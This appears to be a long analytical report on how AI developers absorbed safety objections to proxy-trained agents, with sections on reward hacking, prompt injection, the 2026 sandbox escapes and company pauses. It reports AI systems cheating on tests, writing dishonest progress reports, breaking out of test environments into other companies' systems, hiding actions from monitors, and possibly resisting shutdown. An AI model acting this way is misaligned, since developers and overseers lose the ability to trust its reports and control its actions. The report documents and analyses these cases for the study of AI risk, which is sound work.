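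In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when optimisation against such a stand-in goes too far. Human judges would have been too expensive, so a large scoring network played their part, and smaller networks learned to imitate it. The researchers then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best. The more answers they chose from, the further the chosen ones moved from the model's usual behaviour. If d measures that distance, the gain in the true score closely followed

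gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the quality of the imitation. The gain peaks when d = α / 2β and then falls, even though the imitation's own score keeps rising. Larger imitations trained on more data put off the decline but did not prevent it.

Automatic tests, the other common source of rewards, leave less room for opinion, but a model can pass a test by tampering with it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, though in fewer than 1% at a broader set. In June 2026 METR also found this behaviour, known as reward hacking, in GPT-5.6 Sol while estimating how long a task the model could complete, and it did not consider the resulting figures robust. Cheating makes any such estimate ambiguous, because counting a cheated attempt as a success credits the model with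 work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may miss work it could have done honestly.

Researchers are testing ways to reduce the problem. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote progress reports on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The researchers trained the model to write honest reflections when interrupted, but did not train it on the reports. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the model's patterns for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22, which suggests that the training had worked through those patterns. However, another language model assigned the scores, so even this result relies on a stand-in for what the researchers wanted to know.

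Developers have taken up this objection too. Hardly anyone at the leading companies disputes that models exploit their rewards, and the companies publish figures on the problem and look for remedies. Russell still regards it as a reason to build AI differently. His critics can reply that developers may be able to fix cheating that they can detect and measure. But training can remove only the cheating that somebody notices, and it may teach a model to cheat less visibly.

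### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small group that warned about superintelligent AI. He wrote that the group assumed an advanced AI would act on the world in pursuit of goals. But most software is a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason a far more capable system could not work the same way, and he thought such a system would be much safer.

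The distinction between tools and agents was at first mainly an argument against worrying so much about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) still lists "AI Can be Just a Tool" among sceptics' technical objections to the idea that AI is dangerous. Once developers began to build agents, the same distinction became an argument against that design. If tools are safe because a person decides what to do with their output, an agent that acts without that person lacks the safeguard.

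Two replies to Karnofsky have held up fairly well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in 2012 that a person can check a route on a map but not a plan with thousands of steps and unfamiliar side effects, so keeping a person in charge may not protect anyone. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would replace tools because they are more useful. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step of a 200-step programming task, the approvals alone take an hour and 40 minutes, and a competitor who skips them will finish first.

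Branwen's prediction looks correct. The language models of 2020 were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. By 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that edited files, ran programs and used websites. Critics kept raising objections. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that companies provide advanced AI as a collection of limited services with bounded tasks, instead of a single agent with broad goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that superintelligent agents could be catastrophic and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Bengio is one of the researchers who made deep learning work, so at least this objection comes from someone who helped create the standard design.

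The objection to agency has therefore persisted, and the design has moved towards what the critics feared. Companies also accept a weaker version of the objection, that an agent may do harm, so their engineers limit its access to files and networks, keep records of what it does and use other models to watch it. These measures might contain an agent's mistakes, but they don't address Karnofsky's argument that nobody needed to build the agent.

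### Planning for the current paradigm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) shows how absorption works in practice. It sets out how to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the best 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. Its first assumption is that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which it defines as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding more efficient algorithms.

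The plan treats all three objections as work to be done. To improve the stand-in, the company would use AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. Interpretability would support the other safeguards. For agents, the plan borrows from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider whose access must be limited and actions monitored.

Shah and colleagues give several reasons for assuming that the current paradigm will continue. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and they think this growth could continue until 2030 and keep producing more capable systems. Any rival paradigm would start far behind in funding and trained people. The cost of training a frontier model grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold in all. While existing methods keep improving, companies have less reason to fund risky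 alternatives that may take decades and would leave their existing equipment idle. The team also knew of no alternative that came close to matching the current paradigm.

The team's plan favours measures that a company could quickly add to its existing methods, because very capable systems might arrive by 2030. Some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready by then. The team says it would have to fundamentally reconsider the plan if a new paradigm took over.

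This reasoning is hard to fault for a single safety team. Even someone who thinks the current design is a mistake should want a plan for it, since other companies will build it anyway. But it causes a problem when every team follows it. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that no single firm captures the full benefit of keeping an alternative alive, so each spends less on it than would be good for everyone. The prediction that alternatives will attract little investment then becomes partly self-fulfilling, and the lack of mature alternatives becomes a reason not to fund any. Cowan found the same problem with untried reactor designs.

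A funder in 1995 who backed only approaches with recent rapid progress would probably have passed over neural networks. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the 1980s, but the methods became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly because of chips developed for video games. Hardware now favours the dominant design. Fishman and Hancox-Li give the example of spiking networks, whose units respond only to changes in their inputs, as brain cells do. These networks use much less energy but never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard chips.

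Shah and colleagues also mention a force in the other direction: rising costs should make investors more interested in anything cheaper. Their definition of the paradigm is also broad. Their examples of real alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. Most designs that safety researchers have proposed still rely on learning and search, so they could fit within the paradigm. The preference for measures that a company can add to existing systems is what leaves them out.

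### Designs proposed as safer

Bengio's Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain what it observes, and the other would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. It would learn to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 95%, implies that an action is harmless, and another, with a probability of 5%, implies certain disaster. The average risk of disaster is 5%, but a more cautious guardrail would give extra weight to the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

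LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop the idea, started with about $30 million. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, spent that much on buildings and equipment roughly every five hours in 2024, though far from all of it was for AI. The 2025 proposal described a research plan, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues had earlier tried a related guardrail on a toy gambling problem in which a wrong choice could cause an explosion. Another worry is that anyone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. And if it is mainly used to guard ordinary agents, it will help companies keep the standard design.

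Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, objects to language models mainly because he thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence, but he also claims that his alternative would be easier to control. In a 2022 paper he described a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, then picks the actions that best satisfy its objectives. Engineers would build in some of these objectives as guardrails. He argues that this system could not choose an action without checking it against the guardrails, whereas a language model can ignore its instructions.

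LeCun's approach has attracted far more money than Bengio's. He left Meta at the end of 2025, and his new company raised about $1 billion in 2026. His colleagues at Meta had trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. These results are evidence about planning, but not about the guardrails. All three objections would apply to LeCun's design in some form, because it is openly an agent, its world model is a neural network that nobody can fully read, and its engineers would have to write objectives that capture what people want.

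The third proposal, guaranteed safe AI, demands much more proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, set it out in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within that definition, at least with a high stated probability. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into a related programme. Researchers have proved useful facts about small networks. In 2017, a team verified some properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 processing units. A large language model has millions of units, and "do not harm anyone" is much harder to define than a safe distance between two aircraft. The method seems most promising for bounded systems such as power grids, where engineers have good models of what can go wrong.

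These modest results are weak evidence about which design would be safest, because none of the three has received nearly as many resources as language models have.

### How narrow AI research has become

In a study first released in 2020, Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was narrowing. They applied a topic model to papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work. A topic model is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It might put "layer", "neuron" and "training" in one topic and "logic", "proof" and "rule" in another. It then estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic.

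A simple measure of the field's diversity, calculated from these shares, is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of research are on different topics. This chance is 75% with four equally common topics, and drops to 48% if one topic grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each. More elaborate measures also account for how different the topics are from one another. Klinger and colleagues applied several measures and concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computation, and did less work on other methods, on the ethics of AI and on applications such as health.

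Stagnation is a weaker finding than decline. The field was growing fast, so the number of papers on minority methods could have risen even if their share did not. On the other hand, a count of topics could miss convergence on one design, because researchers in medicine, law and physics could all adopt the same kind of network and still write about different topics.

In a later count, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. If company research is narrower, this shift probably narrowed the field too, although that inference combines two separate studies. Both sets of figures predate ChatGPT, which greatly increased investment in language models.

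### How the meaning of "safety" has widened

Counting papers or speeches about "AI safety" is also a flawed way to measure what became of an objection, because the term now covers more than it used to. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to spread in two directions. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word spread horizontally to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and vertically to milder acts, such as unkindness that was not repeated or deliberate.

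Engineers traditionally call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that in discussions of AI, the word has spread horizontally to discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, and vertically to anxiety and low mood. They think a broader idea of safety can draw attention to harms that engineers used to overlook, but that it also has drawbacks, such as disputes between groups who use the same word for different work. Their evidence consists of definitions and statements by governments, companies and researchers, so it shows that the broad usage exists but not how common it is.

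What counts as widening also depends on the starting point. Extinction is an addition to what engineers usually mean by safety. But many who popularised the phrase "AI safety" in the 2010s worried mainly about losing control of very capable machines, so relative to their usage, the new topics are discrimination, offensive language and mental health.

When the term "AI safety" comes to cover more topics, the field can grow even as an objection to a particular design becomes less common. Suppose that 100 papers on AI safety appear in one year, and 40 of them argue against building a certain kind of system. Ten years later there are 1,000 papers, but only 20 make that argument, while the rest deal with biased hiring software, rude chatbots and better tests. Similarly, the rise in researchers' support for safety work does not necessarily mean that more of them object to a particular design, since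 the later survey defined safety broadly.

Searching by label can also understate activity. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so a search for the old name would show a sudden drop that didn't happen. Searching for a particular fault works better than searching for "safety", but researchers rename faults too. Much of what they now call reward hacking appeared in earlier papers as "specification gaming", and Wiener described the danger without using either term.

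## What deployed AI systems and their developers show

A company's conduct is separate evidence from what people say about a flaw in papers and speeches, because a company can describe a flaw accurately in its manual and still sell the product.

### Prompt injection

Developers of AI agents admit that their products are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compares the model to a drive-through worker. If a customer ordered a burger and then asked for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker would refuse, but a model might comply.

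In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that AI companies were repeating the pattern Vaughan had found at NASA. They know that a model will not follow instructions consistently, especially if an attacker can influence what it reads, yet they let its output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or skip human checks and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

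There is good evidence that companies knew about the weakness. When OpenAI released a web browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, its head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Microsoft warned that hidden content in a document could make its experimental Windows agents leak data or install malicious software. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that most developers were "just pretending" the problem did not exist. His complaint is unfair to the largest companies, which described the problem in writing but still released the agents.

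Many users accepted the risk too. OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025, spread rapidly, although it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life (Krebs on Security, 2026). Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, linked to Rehberger's essay and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

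AI companies also have limited financial reasons to care about safety objections. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* found that the major providers disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate and typically cap damages at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months. A business that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because of an AI agent's mistake could usually recover no more than $50,000. Soda makers near Marseilles trapped their fumes only when their neighbours could win large sums in court, and few customers of AI companies can do that.

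Rehberger pointed to risky products, but he had no records of how companies decided to release them, so he couldn't show that their standards had slipped. A company isn't normalising deviance if it measures a risk and knowingly accepts it, perhaps because it has decided that the benefits are worth it, as people do when they use e-mail despite fraud.

Defenders of agents can also point to layers of safeguards. Suppose that a model follows one hidden instruction in 20, that a second model monitoring it misses one in 10 of those cases, and that limits on the agent's access make half of the remaining ones harmless. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 400 does damage. But the monitoring model is often a language model too, and may fail on the same text. If it misses every instruction the first model follows, one attack in 40 does damage.

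Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what the agent can access. An agent that can't see private data can't leak it, even if someone fools it. Engineers can therefore protect some agents against data theft by limiting their access, without making the model harder to fool, but this removes part of what makes agents like OpenClaw attractive.

The argument was still going on in September 2026. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had made an automatic safeguard the default in its programming agent and had great confidence in it. Rehberger had already found an attack that he said usually got past the safeguard. Both sides assumed people would keep using the agent and disagreed only about how well the safeguard worked. The safety objection is now treated as an engineering problem, which remains unsolved.

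### From February to July 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the new rule. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, it must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead. It no longer has to wait if a competitor is level with it.

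Anthropic's conduct at the time was more cautious than its new policy, which looks like a case of competition weakening an objection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that he said this only months later. Someone who had read only the policy would have concluded that Anthropic had become less willing to wait.

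In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. He wanted the government to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also proposed that leading laboratories set up a way to slow down or pause together. Fudan University notes that this proposal came with strict limitations.

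The first of the year's major incidents became public in July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The incident bore out two of the objections to the standard design. The agents pursued a score instead of the task their developers intended, and they did damage before anyone stepped in.

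Other developers then searched their own records or reported incidents of their own.

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, all of them built by the same outside partner, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.
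- The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.
- Meta's Muse model broke into another company after a mistake in the set-up of a test gave it internet access.
- Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that it did so after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

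Some of these break-ins happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic found its own only by looking back. A count of public incidents at the end of June would have missed them all. The long quiet period before July was therefore poor evidence that agents were staying within their limits.

The tests were not typical of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had switched off Claude's safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what it could do. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also two faults in the model's behaviour. Claude reasoned its way to convenient conclusions, and it was willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models and carried on, as it had with prompt injection.

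Prompt injection did not cause these incidents, though they made the kind of headlines Willison had been waiting for. The agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, not obeying hidden text from an outsider. The publicity therefore strengthened the objections to training on a stand-in and to agents much more than the objection to manipulated inputs.

### Pauses, a letter and a shelved model

After the July incidents, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which makers doubt a system more than its users do. Signing with a thousand colleagues is less risky than speaking alone, so some signers may have previously kept their doubts to themselves. We can't infer from the letter what share of employees agreed, because the companies employ many thousands of people, and those who didn't sign may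 have disagreed or feared for their careers.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had also found weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

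In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, and the company's researchers had raised concerns.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a brake on the overall pace of development.

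According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the six-week delay is partial because smaller experiments are continuing. Fudan University cites Anthropic's estimate that the length of tasks that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, so the delay could set back progress by roughly that much at most.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he wanted the car to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, concluded that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. He assumed that AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level once it began to improve itself. A voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days.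 Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, which would add roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. The law would therefore be a much stronger measure, but it binds nobody unless Congress passes it.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI would base the steps partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

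perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

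### What the responses targeted

A developer can respond to a safety objection by changing the design, containing the system more securely, or developing new systems more slowly. The table sorts the main responses by what each one mainly targets.

| Response | Target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI blocked internet access during training | Containment |
| Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters | Containment |
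| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Pace |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training and adopted a 14-day wait | Pace |
| Employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Pace |
| OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | Pace |
| Anthropic changed its training tasks and data | Design, within the standard type |
| Anthropic began checking whether new algorithms make models harder to monitor | Design, within the standard type |

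Some of the containment work has little to do with the objections to the design. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's restricted clusters are meant to stop hackers from stealing its models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work may be valuable, but a model that is secure against theft may still pursue the wrong goal.

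Evaluators inside companies can check all three kinds of response, so they don't fit any one category. They mainly make outsiders less dependent on what a company chooses to publish. In an earlier essay, from September, Amodei conceded that Anthropic still decided what its long risk reports included and left out.

The check on new algorithms comes closest to a change of design. If Anthropic rejected a method that made models more powerful but harder to monitor, it would give up performance to keep its models readable. OpenAI likewise wants the requirements for passing its first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Both measures might stop the design from becoming more opaque, but developers would still train a large neural network with rewards and run it as an agent.

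In all of these responses, AI companies kept the existing design and tried to run it more carefully, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. In its essay, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei's argument is about how carefully and how fast companies build AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed switching to an alternative such as Bengio's Scientist AI, or going back to tools that only give advice.

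Slowing down could still help with the objections to the design, if developers used the time to learn how to interpret their models or train them better. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this will be enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution will also be enough for much more capable systems, and he says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A company that shares this assumption has no reason to look for another design, even if it takes the risks seriously.

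### Why the companies acted

Comparing developers' behavior before and after the July 2026 incidents can't reliably show whether the incidents made them more cautious. Every leading developer learned of the attack on Hugging Face at about the same time, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with, and several other things changed during the year.

Accidents explain OpenAI's September pause best. The company stopped training after a model got online and resumed once it had addressed that problem by blocking internet access. The attack on Hugging Face also led Anthropic to search its own records. Accidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and they can't explain what he asked for in June.

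Rising capability fits the June proposals better. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises Amodei's September essay, which said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei still thought that a 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature. He wrote that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

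But AI was also becoming more capable in February, when Anthropic weakened its pledge. Greater capability makes a system more dangerous and also gives a company more to lose by falling behind, so it can lead to stricter or looser policy. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the accidents, since a weaker agent could not have broken out of its test.

Commercial interest could explain why the companies want rules that apply to everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain. If an outside audit cost $10 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $100 million, but only 0.02% at one earning $50 billion. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety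 measures. An agreement among the largest developers might both reduce the danger and protect them from newcomers.

A company that sincerely wanted to be careful would also ask for common rules, because it would lose business if it slowed down alone. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026) and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. So we can't tell from the request for shared rules which motive mattered more. Measures that hurt the company's business are better evidence, but outsiders have to rely largely on the companies' own estimates of the damage.

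Tech Trenches argues in detail for the most cynical explanation, that the delay was for publicity. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in a record offering that raised $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Its October filing for the share sale had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the sale, so the delay did not keep its latest products off the market.

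Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. The company was joining a major stock index that day, so some funds had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches also accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal penalties. A desire for publicity doesn't explain the summer's disclosures very well either. Few companies would choose to advertise that their product had broken into someone else's computers, and Google disclosed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

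Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An independent evaluator with access to the company's plans could check when pre-training began and what conditions the model had to meet first. If Anthropic extended the delay even though doing so visibly hurt its business, publicity would be a much less convincing explanation for it.

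## Whether the historical mechanisms apply to AI

People often made earlier technologies safer by using them, finding out what went wrong and fixing it. If AI resembles those technologies, it makes sense to keep the standard design and run it more carefully. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses historical analogies mainly to notice recurring patterns, because AI need not repeat any particular precedent. The comparison holds only if AI shares the conditions that let people correct earlier designs, and informed people disagree about whether it does.

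### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and their examples include electricity and the internet.

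They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but in their view most benefits and harms come from use, which spreads slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings around it. Costly mistakes slow adoption further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could move to harder conditions only as the cars became safer. Carelessness also hurt some of the companies. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. (That comparison covers only four companies, and the effect of Tesla's aggressive approach on its business was still unclear.)

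Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power because organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might behave well only until it had more power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that a company might grow so large that one of its failures would do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it.

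LeCun makes a similar argument about jet engines. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he compared fears of a sudden AI takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of careful refinement. The magazine added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. LeCun accepts that AI may also hurt some people along the way, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His comparison therefore allows for deaths but assumes that people will always survive to investigate what went wrong.

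### The argument that there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), reject that assumption. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky explained why he expects no second attempt.

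His first example is Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could go there to repair it, so engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA permanently lost contact and could not send a correction. Developers likewise plan to retrain or shut down an AI that misbehaves, but this works only if the AI does not resist them.

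The second example, about testing, is NASA's Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics well and had experience with earlier probes, but it couldn't reproduce the whole journey on Earth.

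Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. He points out that France could lose many battles in 1940 and learn from them, but could lose the war only once. He worries that safe experiments have to use systems that can't overpower humanity, and that such systems may behave well because they lack that power. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a sensible thief would repay the small loan too.

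Commenters on *Irretrievability* collected earlier replies to this argument. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that developers can learn a lot about alignment (making an AI do what people intend) from trial and error. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and Joe Carlsmith suggested that developers might catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from that. One commenter noted that both sides expect some lessons from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones, but disagree about how many. The essay's analogies can't show how many will. Having only one attempt also makes failure more serious without making it more likely. As another commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one attempt in 1940, and it succeeded.

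A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The history of other technologies is most useful for answering the third.

### Five conditions

Earlier cases suggest five conditions that help people correct a dangerous design. Few technologies met them all.

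| Condition | Earlier example | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is visible and traceable | Air crashes | For some sudden failures, but rarely for slow or diffuse harm |
| Failures are small enough to learn from | Jet engines | So far, but people disagree about much more capable systems |
| The fault can be fixed without replacing the design | Waste heat from reactors | Partly, mainly through protections outside the model |
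| A practical alternative exists | Rust | For some narrow uses, but not for general-purpose models |
| Critics are independent of the makers | Patterson on lead | Many are, but they depend on companies for access |

### Tracing harm to its cause

After a transport accident, investigators can usually link the harm to a fault in the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still can't agree on how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

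The break-ins of 2026 were closer to transport because the agents left records that investigators could study, although some companies found their own incidents only by searching for them. A tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis was also closer to transport, because researchers could check its predictions once it became clear, soon afterward, which patients had the disease. The tool appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

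Harm to what people believe would be much harder to trace. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which a language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users take this as independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, the group becomes fixed on a false belief if

number of users × a × b > 1

Here a is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, b is the weight each user gives to the AI's, and a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 users, a and b need only be slightly above 0.1. In records of real conversations, the team found that the range of ideas in users' messages shrank after some new GPT models were released but grew in other cases. Their formula leaves out fact-checking and other corrections, and they studied beliefs rather than accidents. If the effect is real, however, it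 poses the same problem that misled Kehoe about lead, because researchers will struggle to find an unexposed comparison group when nearly everyone uses similar models.

### Learning from survivable failures

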